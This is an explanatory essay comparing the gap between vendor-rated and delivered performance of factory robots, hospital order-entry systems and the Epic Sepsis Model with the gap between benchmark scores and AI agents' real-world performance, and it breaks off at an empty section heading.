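# Why automation in factories, hospitals and warehouses often fell short of its vendors' claims, and what this teaches about testing AI agents

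## What a vendor promises and what a site receives

Factories, hospitals and warehouses have bought a great deal of automation, usually based on a figure the vendor promised, such as parts per hour, errors avoided or wages saved. The installed system often fell short of that figure, mostly for practical reasons. Those reasons are also relevant to AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or company software. Developers advertise agents by their test scores, which, like the vendors' figures, are measured away from the buyer's site.

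In 1982 General Motors announced that it was building a "factory of the future" at Saginaw, Michigan. GM had lost $763 million two years before, and its chief executive, Roger Smith, had returned from a Toyota factory determined to automate. According to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, the plan called for 4,000 robots to run production and for cutting up to two years from GM's five-year production cycle. By 1988 GM was investing $52 million in the automated manufacture of front-wheel-drive axles at Saginaw's Vanguard plant. Kochan's *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts* (1988) reported that the machining area was fully working but the assembly area had barely reached commissioning. Nobody had yet built the automated kitting system, which would gather the parts for each assembly into a set.

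The contrast is a little unfair because GM meant Vanguard as a testing ground for new equipment, with only 42 workers over two shifts according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*, and a test plant does not have to support a whole company. Nobody can say exactly how far the result fell short of the original plan, either, because accounts of the plan vary so much. Assembly Magazine dates the "Factory of the Future" project to 1984 and gives a different target, 14,000 robots across GM by the end of the decade, up from 302 in 1980. A commentary in Fortune (2025) likewise starts the story in October 1984, with a New York Times headline about GM's robot factory.

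A WardsAuto journalist who covered the car industry at the time recalls that people generally expected the new technology to wipe out a Japanese cost advantage of $2,000 a car. By 1985, after four years of heavy spending, GM's internal reports showed that advantage unchanged, according to *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a case study from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business. The case study also reports that in 1986 GM built 11.7 cars per employee, Ford 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. That comparison probably overstates Toyota's lead, because GM made over two-thirds of its own parts, and a company that makes its parts needs more people per car than one that buys them. But Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan of UCLA, whose research the case study cites, found that productivity in GM's plants was already behind Toyota's and declined further between 1984 and 1991.

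### Sellers, integrators, buyers and operators

Saginaw was a plan for industrial robots, programmable arms that weld, paint and move parts. These robots are a successful product: factories installed 542,076 of them in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Carmakers are still the largest users in the United States, with 13,500 of the 38,000 robots installed in 2025, according to the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The shortfalls are therefore gaps between what a particular buyer expected from an installation and what it got, not evidence that robots fail to work.

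A robot maker sells an arm, which is no use to a factory by itself. Somebody has to fit a gripper or a welding torch, fence the machine off, arrange for parts to reach it and write its program. The complete setup is called a cell, and the firm that puts it together is called an integrator. According to The Robot Report, the integrator usually helps the manufacturer define the problem, builds and tests a solution, moves it to the factory, connects it to the systems there, trains the operators and leaves once the machine and operators are working. The first test therefore takes place before the move, and later changes, such as a new part or a worn fixture, happen after the people who understood the cell best have left.

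Robot makers have tried to remove the need for integrators by selling cobots, robots designed to work next to people and supposedly simple enough for the buyer to set up alone. In *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year, partner layer*, Stieler (2026) calls it a myth that cobots would make integrators obsolete. Stieler is a consultant whose firm studies the integrator market, so he has some interest in its importance, but he is specific about what even a simple robot still requires: knowledge of the application, peripheral equipment and a risk assessment.

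Large buyers sometimes do the integrator's job themselves. In the 1980s, a Ford laboratory certified every new robot, designed its accompanying hardware and set its cycle times, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Robots in an auto lab show off the drill that assembly lines*. GM went further and became a seller. Its robot venture, GMF, took 26% of the American robot market in 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*, but orders from GM made up 70% of GMF's business, so its sales mostly reflected GM's own plans rather than demand from the wider market.

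GM's most ambitious scheme of the period failed at the integration stage. The company planned to build its next family cars, code-named GM10, without a conventional assembly line. Driverless carriers called automated guided vehicles would move each car body between independent workstations, so a faulty car could wait or leave for repair without delaying the others. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported in 1986 that GM had returned to the conventional line because the computers and vehicles still had too many bugs and the programme risked running late. Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem."

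Hospitals divide the same roles differently. The main products are electronic health records, which hold a patient's notes and results; order entry, through which doctors prescribe drugs and request tests on a screen instead of on paper; and prediction models, which calculate from the record how likely a patient is to deteriorate. A software company sells the product, and the hospital's IT staff, often with the vendor's engineers or outside consultants, decide what the menus contain, which warnings appear and how the system connects to the laboratory and the pharmacy. Executives sign the contract. Doctors and nurses use the system all day, though many of them had no part in choosing it.

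An automated warehouse combines conveyors, sorting machines, mobile robots that bring shelves to a worker, and software that directs them. One company is often both vendor and integrator. The buyer is a retailer, a grocer or a logistics firm, and the operators are the pickers and maintenance technicians. AI agents already involve a similar chain of parties. A developer sells access to the model, a software team connects it to the company's files and accounts, a manager pays for it, and employees have to work with its output.

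### Rated performance, delivered performance and the gap

In each of these settings, *rated performance* is the speed, accuracy or saving that a vendor states for a system, usually measured under conditions the vendor chose. *Delivered performance* is what the system achieves at the buyer's site, on the buyer's work, counting only results the buyer can use. For example, if a cell welds 60 doors an hour and a worker has to weld five of them again, its delivered performance is 55 doors an hour.

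For AI agents, a *benchmark* usually takes the place of the rating. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and developers use to compare systems. The *deployment gap* is the difference between the performance a test or vendor reports and the delivered performance. The gap favours the buyer when a system does better on site than in the test.

The gap between what a vendor promises and what a site receives can be calculated only if both are measured in the same unit, and often they are not. A benchmark score is a percentage of tasks solved, while an employer wants to know how many hours of work the agent saves or how many customer requests it resolves. A hospital may be told a model's statistical accuracy when it wants to know how many deaths the model prevents. The comparison is easier in factories because vendors and factories both measure output in parts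 per hour. This is one reason production engineers have had a standard way of measuring the gap for over forty years.

### The factory's own measure

The measure is overall equipment effectiveness, or OEE, which Seiichi Nakajima introduced in 1982 as part of a Japanese approach to machine maintenance. It is the product of three fractions:

- availability: the time the machine ran, divided by the time the plant had scheduled it to run;
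- speed: the parts it made, divided by the parts it would have made in that running time at its ideal rate;
- quality: the good parts, divided by all the parts it made.

Multiplying these cancels out the running time and the total parts made, leaving the number of good parts divided by the number the machine would have made at its ideal rate through every scheduled minute. An OEE of 100% means no stoppages, no slow running and no scrap. If the ideal rate is the vendor's rated speed, then rated speed times OEE gives the delivered figure, in good parts per scheduled hour.

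A manager can raise a plant's overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) without increasing its output. Time outside the schedule does not count, so reclassifying a weekly two-hour stoppage as planned maintenance raises the availability score. Setting a low ideal rate raises the speed score. Engineers have proposed several versions of the formula, which differ most in how they calculate availability. OEE figures from two factories are comparable only if both used the same definitions.

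OEE also has a blind spot that matters more for the present subject. It covers only the parts that somebody feeds to the machine. Suppose a gripper cannot hold castings above a certain width, and workers set those castings aside for a manual bench. The machine's OEE can be excellent while a good part of the day's work never goes near it. Cases outside the range a system was designed for are *exceptions*, and usually a person has to handle them. To see the whole gap, the buyer needs a fourth fraction, the share of cases the machine can handle at all:

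delivered output = rated speed × share of cases handled × availability × speed × quality

A vendor rates a hypothetical automated cell at 60 parts an hour. Mixed parts arrive on a conveyor at that rate. The cell can handle 85% of them, it is available 80% of the time, it runs at its rated speed whenever it runs, and inspectors accept 95% of what it makes.

| Step | Share that passes | Parts an hour remaining |
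| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts arriving | – | 60.0 |
| Cell is able to handle the part | 85% | 51.0 |
| Cell is available when the part arrives | 80% | 40.8 |
| Cell runs at rated speed | 100% | 40.8 |
| Inspector accepts the result | 95% | 38.8 |

The buyer paid for a capacity of 60 parts and gets about 39 good ones. None of the fractions would look alarming on its own, and their average, leaving out the perfect score for speed, is 87%. Of the 21 missing parts, nine are exceptions, about ten arrive while the cell is down and two fail inspection. If the cell also ran at 90% of its rated speed, output would drop to 35. The Tuck case study reports that glitches in computer-integrated systems held some GM plants to 50% of capacity. If the example cell's availability were 50% instead of 80%, it would deliver 24 parts.

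The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that parts arrive in a mixed stream, so each exception takes a slot the cell could have used for another part. If workers sort the parts beforehand and keep the cell supplied with those it can handle, it makes about 46 good parts an hour, and the exceptions pile up on the manual bench instead of reducing the cell's output. The second is that each fraction is for this site and applies to what is left after the previous step. A buyer who takes the availability from the vendor's trial and the reject rate from another customer has only an estimate, which is probably too high if those figures came from easier parts.

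The same breakdown applies to software, though less precisely. A hospital prediction model can score only patients whose records contain the measurements it needs, and a correct warning is useless if it appears after the doctor has begun treatment. For an AI agent, a benchmark score corresponds roughly to the quality fraction alone. Benchmark builders normally include only tasks that an agent could complete with the tools provided, so the share of cases handled is close to 100% by design. In a company, some requests depend on a system the agent can't log in to, or on something that one colleague knows and never wrote down. An agent that scores 95% on a benchmark may be able to attempt only two-thirds of the work it receives there. At the same success rate, it would complete about 63% of that work, before any other losses.

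Multiplication also helps explain how informed people misjudged the robots of the 1980s. *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, a US government assessment of 1984, found the technologies "quite adequate technically" for the vast majority of near-term applications. That may well have been correct for each component. The same assessment expected much larger benefits from integrated systems than from single machines, and noted that integration tends to change management, product design and the flow of materials throughout a factory. The buyer has to get those changes right, and no rating of the equipment covers them.

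### What the product leaves out

A buyer who knows all five numbers still can't tell whether the purchase was a good one, because the formula has no term for labour. Somebody has to deal with the nine exceptions an hour, rework the rejects, clear the stoppages and keep the program up to date. GM's highly automated Hamtramck plant in Detroit, with its 260 robots, was still going to employ 4,500 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at GM, Ford and Chrysler, told the Tuck School that the planners of fully automated factories had replaced direct labour with indirect labour and huge capital costs, and that the technicians cost much more than the hourly workers they displaced.

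Cost is missing too. A factory that needs 60 good parts an hour from the example cell has to buy a second one, which doubles the equipment bill it had planned on. That money could also have been spent on something else. In 1986 GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, observed that the $34.7 billion the company planned to invest over the following years could buy Toyota and Nissan at market prices.

Finally, the calculation assumes the vendor's figure of 60 is accurate. If the vendor timed the cell on its easiest part, with an engineer standing by, and the true rate on ordinary parts is 50, the same fractions leave the buyer with 32.

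## How common the shortfall is, and where automation delivered

Saginaw became a standard example because it went badly, so it can't show how often automation falls short. Measuring that requires a sample of ordinary projects. Researchers collected such samples in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly of "advanced manufacturing technology", their term for robots, computer-controlled machine tools and the systems that link them. The samples are small, and the failure rate depends heavily on what the researcher counted as failure.

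Voss (1988), in *Success and failure in advanced manufacturing technology*, distinguished technical success from business success, which he defined as realising the full benefits of the technology. He found that outright failure was rare, while failure to get all the benefits was much more common. Technical success was not enough to secure them.

### Seven factories, several failure rates

Boer, Hill and Krabbendam (1990), in *FMS Implementation Management*, studied seven companies in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands between 1984 and 1988. Each had bought a flexible manufacturing system, a group of computer-controlled machine tools, linked by automatic handling, that can work on several different parts at once. The researchers learned each company's goals for the system mainly from project leaders and compared them with the results. A maker of coal-mining equipment met seven of its 13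 goals, or 54%. Across the seven companies, the share of goals met ranged from 33% to 75% and averaged 55%. The scoring was strict, because it counted partly met goals as missed and ignored unplanned benefits. It was also crude, because it gave minor and vital goals equal weight.

The same seven factories produce very different failure rates:

| What counts as failure | Companies that failed |
| --- | --- |
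| Missing at least one goal | 7 of 7 |
| Missing the operational goals at the time set | 6 of 7 |
| Meeting fewer than half of the goals | 2 of 7 |
| Doubting that the purchase was right | a minority |

Critics of automation can accurately quote the top row, and vendors can accurately quote the bottom one. But even some of the satisfied companies in the bottom row had trouble with their systems. One British company still had not formally accepted its system, installed in 1984, because of software bugs. A Dutch company had so many problems with its first system that the company replaced it entirely with a newer one from the same supplier.

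Seven companies are also too few to give a precise percentage. Six out of seven is 86%, but even if the seven had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to nearly 100%. They were instead early buyers of an immature technology, and Boer and colleagues expected later buyers to have fewer technical problems.

Larger surveys gave more favourable results, though they used a test that was easier to pass. The Policy Studies Institute, a British research body, studied 248 plants that used robots and 363 that did not. According to Cusack's summary in *Industrial Robots in the UK* (1988), 81% of users thought their robots worthwhile and 61% thought they had increased profitability. So at least a fifth of users thought their robots worthwhile without believing that they had raised profits. The institute did the study for the robot industry's trade association, and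 presumably counted plants that had scrapped their robots as non-users.

Other samples leaned towards success in more obvious ways. *Progress toward the 'factory of the future'* describes Boston University surveys from 1982–83 that targeted leading adopters of automation and the suppliers that had sold the most of it. Such a sample is useful for studying best practice but is a poor guide to how often projects disappoint. *A longitudinal survey of robot usage in Australia* (Orr, 1996) reported mostly favourable findings from 32 companies in 1990 and 58 in 1993, but about half of the companies approached had not taken part.

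The biggest collection of cases from the period was a database of more than 400 flexible manufacturing systems around the world, held at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. In *Flexible Manufacturing Systems (FMS)*, Tchijov and Alabian (1988) used it to compare each system's cost with its results. The cheapest systems, at around $1 million, did best, and those costing $3–4 million did worst. Only very expensive systems matched the cheap ones. Tchijov and Alabian warned that the pattern among cheaper systems was statistically weak and that the underlying figures were hard to measure. Many records were also incomplete, and only 14 systems had figures for both inventory and lead time, the time from order to delivery. The main limitation here is that the database compared each system with conventional machinery, not with its vendor's claims, so it can show that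 a system cut lead time by a factor of four but not whether the vendor had promised a factor of six.

General failure rates for automation also circulate without any survey to support them. Rivera (2007), for example, introduces a failure rate for computer-integrated manufacturing (linking a whole plant through computers) with the words "some believe". Such a figure isn't useful evidence unless somebody can say which projects it covers.

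### Gains across countries and firms

Economists have better data on a different question, which is whether users of automation do better than they would have done without it. The best-known study is by Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, who compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated an equation of this form:

growth in labour productivity = a + b × rank of the industry by growth in robot density + controls + error

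Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and robot density is the number of robots per million hours worked. The coefficient b measures how much faster productivity grew in industries that added the most robots than in those that added the fewest.

A correlation between robot use and productivity growth would be hard to interpret, since thriving industries may have had more money for robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore also measured the share of each industry's hours in 1980, before robots were common, that went to occupations whose tasks robots could later do, such as welding and painting. An industry with a large share had a reason to buy robots that did not depend on how well it was doing in the 1990s. In a summary for the LSE, they reported that this share strongly predicted robot use after 1993 but had no significant relationship with productivity growth before robots arrived.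 One would expect this pattern if robots caused the later difference in productivity growth.

By one estimate, robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, one sixth of the total. Over 14 years, that compounds to productivity about 5% higher than it would have been without robots.

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) fairly criticised the size of the effect in *Robots at Work?*, because the sample included industries with almost no robots, such as education and construction. Outside manufacturing and mining, robot density rose by an average of 0.032 robots per million hours, compared with 1.8 within them. Ranking the industries gave these tiny differences far too much weight. When Bekhtiar and colleagues kept only manufacturing and mining, the effect on labour productivity halved. Their estimates for 2010–15 were similar in size but too imprecise to rely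 on.

Almeida and Sequeira (2023), in *Robots at work*, extended the analysis to 25 countries and a later period. The estimated difference in productivity growth between the industries that added the most robots and those that added the fewest was 5.6 to 8.4 percentage points in 1997–2007, depending on the method, and 1.3 to 2.8 points in 2008–2017. The effect is still positive in both re-examinations, but 0.36 points is probably too high an estimate of the current benefit of robots.

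*Robots and firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) looks at individual firms rather than industry averages. It uses an annual survey of Spanish manufacturers that covered about 5,500 firms between 1990 and 2016 and asked whether they used robots. Firms that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 had over 50% more jobs by 2016 than in 1998, while firms that never adopted them had lost more than 20%. But this raw comparison greatly overstates the effect of robots, because the adopters were larger and more productive to begin with.

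To allow for earlier differences between firms that adopted robots and firms that didn't, Koch and colleagues compared how both groups changed over the same years, giving more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand. By this comparison, adopters' output still rose by 20–25% within four years of adoption, employment rose by about 10%, and labour's share of costs fell by five to seven percentage points. This is strong evidence that robots substantially benefited the firms that bought them, although the method can't adjust for differences that the survey did not record, such as a new manager who brought in robots along with other improvements.

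Robot users gained some of their extra output by taking business from competitors. When their share of an industry's sales rose from zero to a half, firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs. Bonfiglioli and her co-authors, who tracked robot imports by individual firms, also found higher productivity but only a weak effect on total sales. These studies give buyers more reason to expect a robot to cut production costs than to bring in customers.

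The gain also depended on how firms recruited workers. *Robots and firms’ labour search* (Beneito, Garcia-Vega and colleagues, 2024) used data on Spanish firms for 1997–2016 and estimated that robots raised productivity by around 10.4%. Firms that used robots and also recruited through temporary work agencies gained about another 8.4%, which the paper attributes to a better match between the workers and the new equipment.

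### Order entry in hospitals

Electronic order entry in hospitals is supposed to prevent drug injuries, and researchers have measured whether it does. Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled studies that compared it with paper. They expressed each result as a risk ratio, which is the rate of errors or injuries with order entry divided by the rate with paper. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means half the rate.

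Across 16 studies, the pooled rate of medication errors with the system was 0.46 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60). Six of the studies also counted preventable injuries, which fell in all six, with a pooled ratio of 0.47 (0.31 to 0.71). Few other products described in this field have been shown to halve the harm they were meant to prevent.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Thirteen of the 16 studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced the system, so they cannot separate the effect of order entry from that of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as extra pharmacists or a safety campaign. Most of the hospitals were academic centres, often with software their own staff had written.

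The individual results for medication errors also ranged widely, from an 84% fall (a ratio of 0.16) to a doubling (2.08). Nuckols and colleagues calculated that 99% of this variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Part of it came from how common errors had been at the start. Their model predicted a ratio of 0.08 where errors had affected nearly every hospital stay, but 1.90, an increase, where they had affected only 3.6% of stays. Since the studies defined and detected errors differently, a high starting rate may partly reflect a more thorough search for errors.

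Scale may have mattered too. The pooled ratio was 0.38 in studies limited to certain wards and 0.78 in the four hospital-wide studies. The interval for the hospital-wide studies ran from 0.36 to 1.70, which is compatible with a large fall or a large rise. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that scale matters, but a hospital about to install a system everywhere should not count on matching the result from a few wards.

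Two of the studies found more medication errors but fewer injuries. Nuckols and colleagues suggest that the systems prevented dangerous errors while creating fairly harmless ones, such as duplicate orders, or just made errors easier to detect.

### How a large gain can still be a disappointment

These gains are compatible with the missed goals in the factory surveys because economists and medical researchers compare the result with what would have happened without the machine, while buyers compare it with what they were promised. The automated cell in the earlier example was rated at 60 parts an hour and delivered about 39 good ones. If workers had previously made 25 an hour by hand, the cell raised output by more than half and still fell 35% short of its rating. Similarly, on the pooled figures, a hospital that bought order entry to eliminate preventable drug injuries would still have nearly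 half of them.

An average also hides how many buyers got less than they were promised. Suppose a vendor promises ten factories a 30% increase in output. Three get 40%, four get 15%, two get nothing and one loses 10%. The average gain is 17%, which is large by economists' standards. Yet seven of the ten factories fell short of 30%, and three would have produced as much or more without buying.

Results can also depend on when they are measured, because productivity often dips after a new system arrives. Six of the seven companies that Boer and colleagues studied missed their operational goals at the time set, but some may have met them later. Koch and colleagues' output figure, by contrast, covers four years.

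### Which cases reach print

The published cases are biased in two opposite directions. One bias is toward failures, because a company that loses a lot of money on robots attracts reporters, business schools and eventually historians. GM's plants appear in all these accounts partly because GM was enormous and its plans were public. Anyone who learned about automation only from famous cases would think it usually fails badly.

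Quiet disappointments leave far fewer records. If a factory buys an automated cell that pays for itself in seven years instead of three, nobody has much reason to write about it. A manager who cancels a pilot rarely publishes the results, and the vendor certainly won't. A company that tries an AI agent for three months and lets the subscription lapse rarely publishes anything either. Because these cases are missing, the published record makes automation look more successful than it is.

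A vendor's list of satisfied customers can be accurate and still mislead a buyer in the same way. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Beating Murphy's Law* describes an aluminium company that installed a new kind of pump at its furnace. The pump had already worked in more than a dozen steel operations and at least one other aluminium foundry, so a buyer who called those customers would probably have heard almost nothing but good reports. At this company, however, a component turned brittle in the heat, spare parts were very slow to arrive, and the operators had to feed the furnace in smaller, more frequent loads.

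Nuckols and colleagues looked for signs that studies with poor results had gone unpublished and found none. But statistical checks for missing studies work badly with 16 studies whose results vary this much, and they can't account for hospitals that never measured their errors.

The famous disasters make the typical failure look more expensive than it is, and the missing pilots make modest failures look less common than they are. These two biases affect different things, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

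### What can be said about a base rate

On this evidence, early buyers of advanced manufacturing technology usually missed some of their goals, often by a wide margin. Total failure was much rarer. Robots and order entry produced gains on average, but some sites saw no improvement or got worse results.

The evidence does not support a single failure rate for automation. To calculate one, researchers would need to list all purchases, including cancelled ones, record what the vendor promised at signing, and measure the same result at every site after the same length of time. None of the studies above did this. The factory surveys recorded goals but covered few companies or selected ones, and the large economic studies had no record of what each buyer expected.

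Recent surveys have not shown how often AI falls short. ICAMS (2025), a survey of American manufacturers published by Auburn University, found that AI had grown faster than any other factory technology in both adoption and perceived value, though most manufacturers were still in the early stages. The survey sorted companies into five stages: awareness, researching, evaluating, implementing and using. The last stage would include factories whose AI systems disappoint as well as those whose systems pay for themselves.

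## When the reported number measures something other than the result wanted

An accurate figure from a vendor can still mislead a buyer if it measures something other than the result the buyer wants. This happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals installed to warn them of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals wanted the program to recognise sepsis before doctors did.

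The model comes from Epic Systems, which supplied health record software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it calculates a score between 0 and 100 from the patient's record, including any antibiotics that doctors have ordered. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic gave its accuracy as an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

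The AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would have an AUC of 0.5, and a model that ranked every septic patient above every other patient would have an AUC of 1. The curve plots the share of septic patients flagged against the share of other patients flagged at every possible threshold, so the AUC does not depend on the threshold a hospital chooses for its alerts.

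In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test on data its developer had not used. They found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the model's advantage over chance was at most half of what had been reported.

### Where the difference came from

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the discrepancy to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic counted every case that a hospital had billed as sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In effect, Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that doctors noticed, at the time they noticed it. Cases that nobody recognised or billed for did not count, though those patients might have gained the most from a warning.

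The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition closer to the government's and counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. Because they changed both the definition and the timing, and tested a different hospital, their result can't show how much each change mattered. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Across 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, they kept the model and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only the point at which they stopped counting scores.

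| Scores counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria were met and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs of treatment. Doctors may place these orders when they suspect sepsis, and in 85% of sepsis cases at least one came before the patient met the formal criteria.

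Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the patient's score, which crosses the threshold at 12.20, and the patient meets the formal criteria at one o'clock. An evaluation that counts every score before one o'clock credits the model with a correct warning 40 minutes ahead, but the doctor learned nothing from the warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects some of the model's data reflect what clinicians already suspected.

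Part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 probably occurred because records contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also tested a basic model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. By that comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from the difficulty of predicting early, and the rest from its reliance on orders. The Epic model's early scores were useless for finding patients whom doctors had not yet noticed.

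In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) reported similar results from two county emergency departments, where the median correct prediction came zero minutes before sepsis.

### Why most of the alerts were false

A hospital cannot work out from the AUC alone, even a correctly measured one, how many alerts its staff will have to answer, because that number depends on the threshold and on how common sepsis is. Michigan's threshold was a score of 6. At that setting, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83% of the patients without sepsis (its specificity).

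Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. Out of 1,000 hospitalisations, then:

- 70 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 33% of them, which makes 23 correct alerts;
- 930 patients do not have sepsis, and the model flags 17% of them, which makes 158 false alerts.

Only 23 of the 181 flagged patients have sepsis, or about 13%. The researchers' own figure, from unrounded numbers, was 12%. The general formula is:

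share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Most of the alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by about 13 to one. Even if the model had flagged all 70 septic patients, the 158 false alerts would have been more than two-thirds of all alerts. At a sensitivity of 33%, half of the alerts would be correct only if the model flagged no more than 23 of the 930 patients without sepsis, a specificity of about 97.5%.

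Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis that would develop in the next four hours, they would have to examine 109 to find one case, Healthcare Innovation reported. The same article described the model as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a fair paraphrase of the AUC but could easily be misread as 63% of alerts being correct.

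### Epic's reply

Epic replied that Michigan had used a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that the analysis left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of septic patients it already missed. It would not have improved the AUC, because the AUC covers every threshold. Michigan's threshold was also within the range of five to eight that Epic suggested.

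Epic argued more convincingly that the model's purpose was to find patients whom doctors might otherwise miss. In a statement that Jercich quotes, the company said the model would probably have identified 183 such patients in the Michigan data. The model had flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers cited the same 183 patients as evidence against the model, because they were only 7% of all septic patients.

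The 7% is a little unfair to Epic, since it includes patients whom doctors had already treated promptly. The model missed 1,709 septic patients, but 60% of them still got timely antibiotics, according to Healthcare Innovation. That leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The model therefore flagged 183 of the roughly 870 patients who weren't treated promptly, or 21%. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one. That might be worthwhile if a check takes a nurse two minutes, but much less so if every alert interrupts a doctor.

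Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. He thought billing codes alone were too imprecise and did not capture what mattered to hospitals or patients.

### Other hospitals and a revised model

Michigan's result was fairly typical. A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals examined why the model's accuracy varied. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*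 combined data from these hospitals with two other studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which it trained on a clinical definition of sepsis and allowed hospitals to retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The original version's AUC at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Epic had largely closed the gap between the AUC it reported and the AUC outsiders measured.

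Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The AUC also left out some of the patients who most needed attention. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded those who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. Like the castings too wide for the gripper, these patients are exceptions, and they made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases.

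In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters without showing its scores to clinicians. This avoided a problem in live evaluations, where an alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and drugs that later count as evidence of sepsis. The same scores had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

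The mix of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and it is fairly easy to rank people with minor complaints below the seriously ill. On the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.89 for everyone but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to find sepsis among its admitted patients. Dutta and colleagues also cite a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi, which found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version in an emergency department.

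The method of counting predictions can make just as large a difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. When they judged each hospitalisation by its highest score in the relevant period, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

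The hourly method is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding what to do about an alert now. But 0.62 is probably an underestimate for a hospital that retrains the model, because Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version. Dutta and colleagues used a locally trained copy and found 0.84 for predictions over the next eight hours.

Hospitals ultimately want fewer deaths, and there is little evidence on whether the model prevents any. Dutta and colleagues mention one before-and-after study suggesting a benefit. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts based on the original model began. However, the study identified patients by billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no lives were saved.

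### Code that passes the tests

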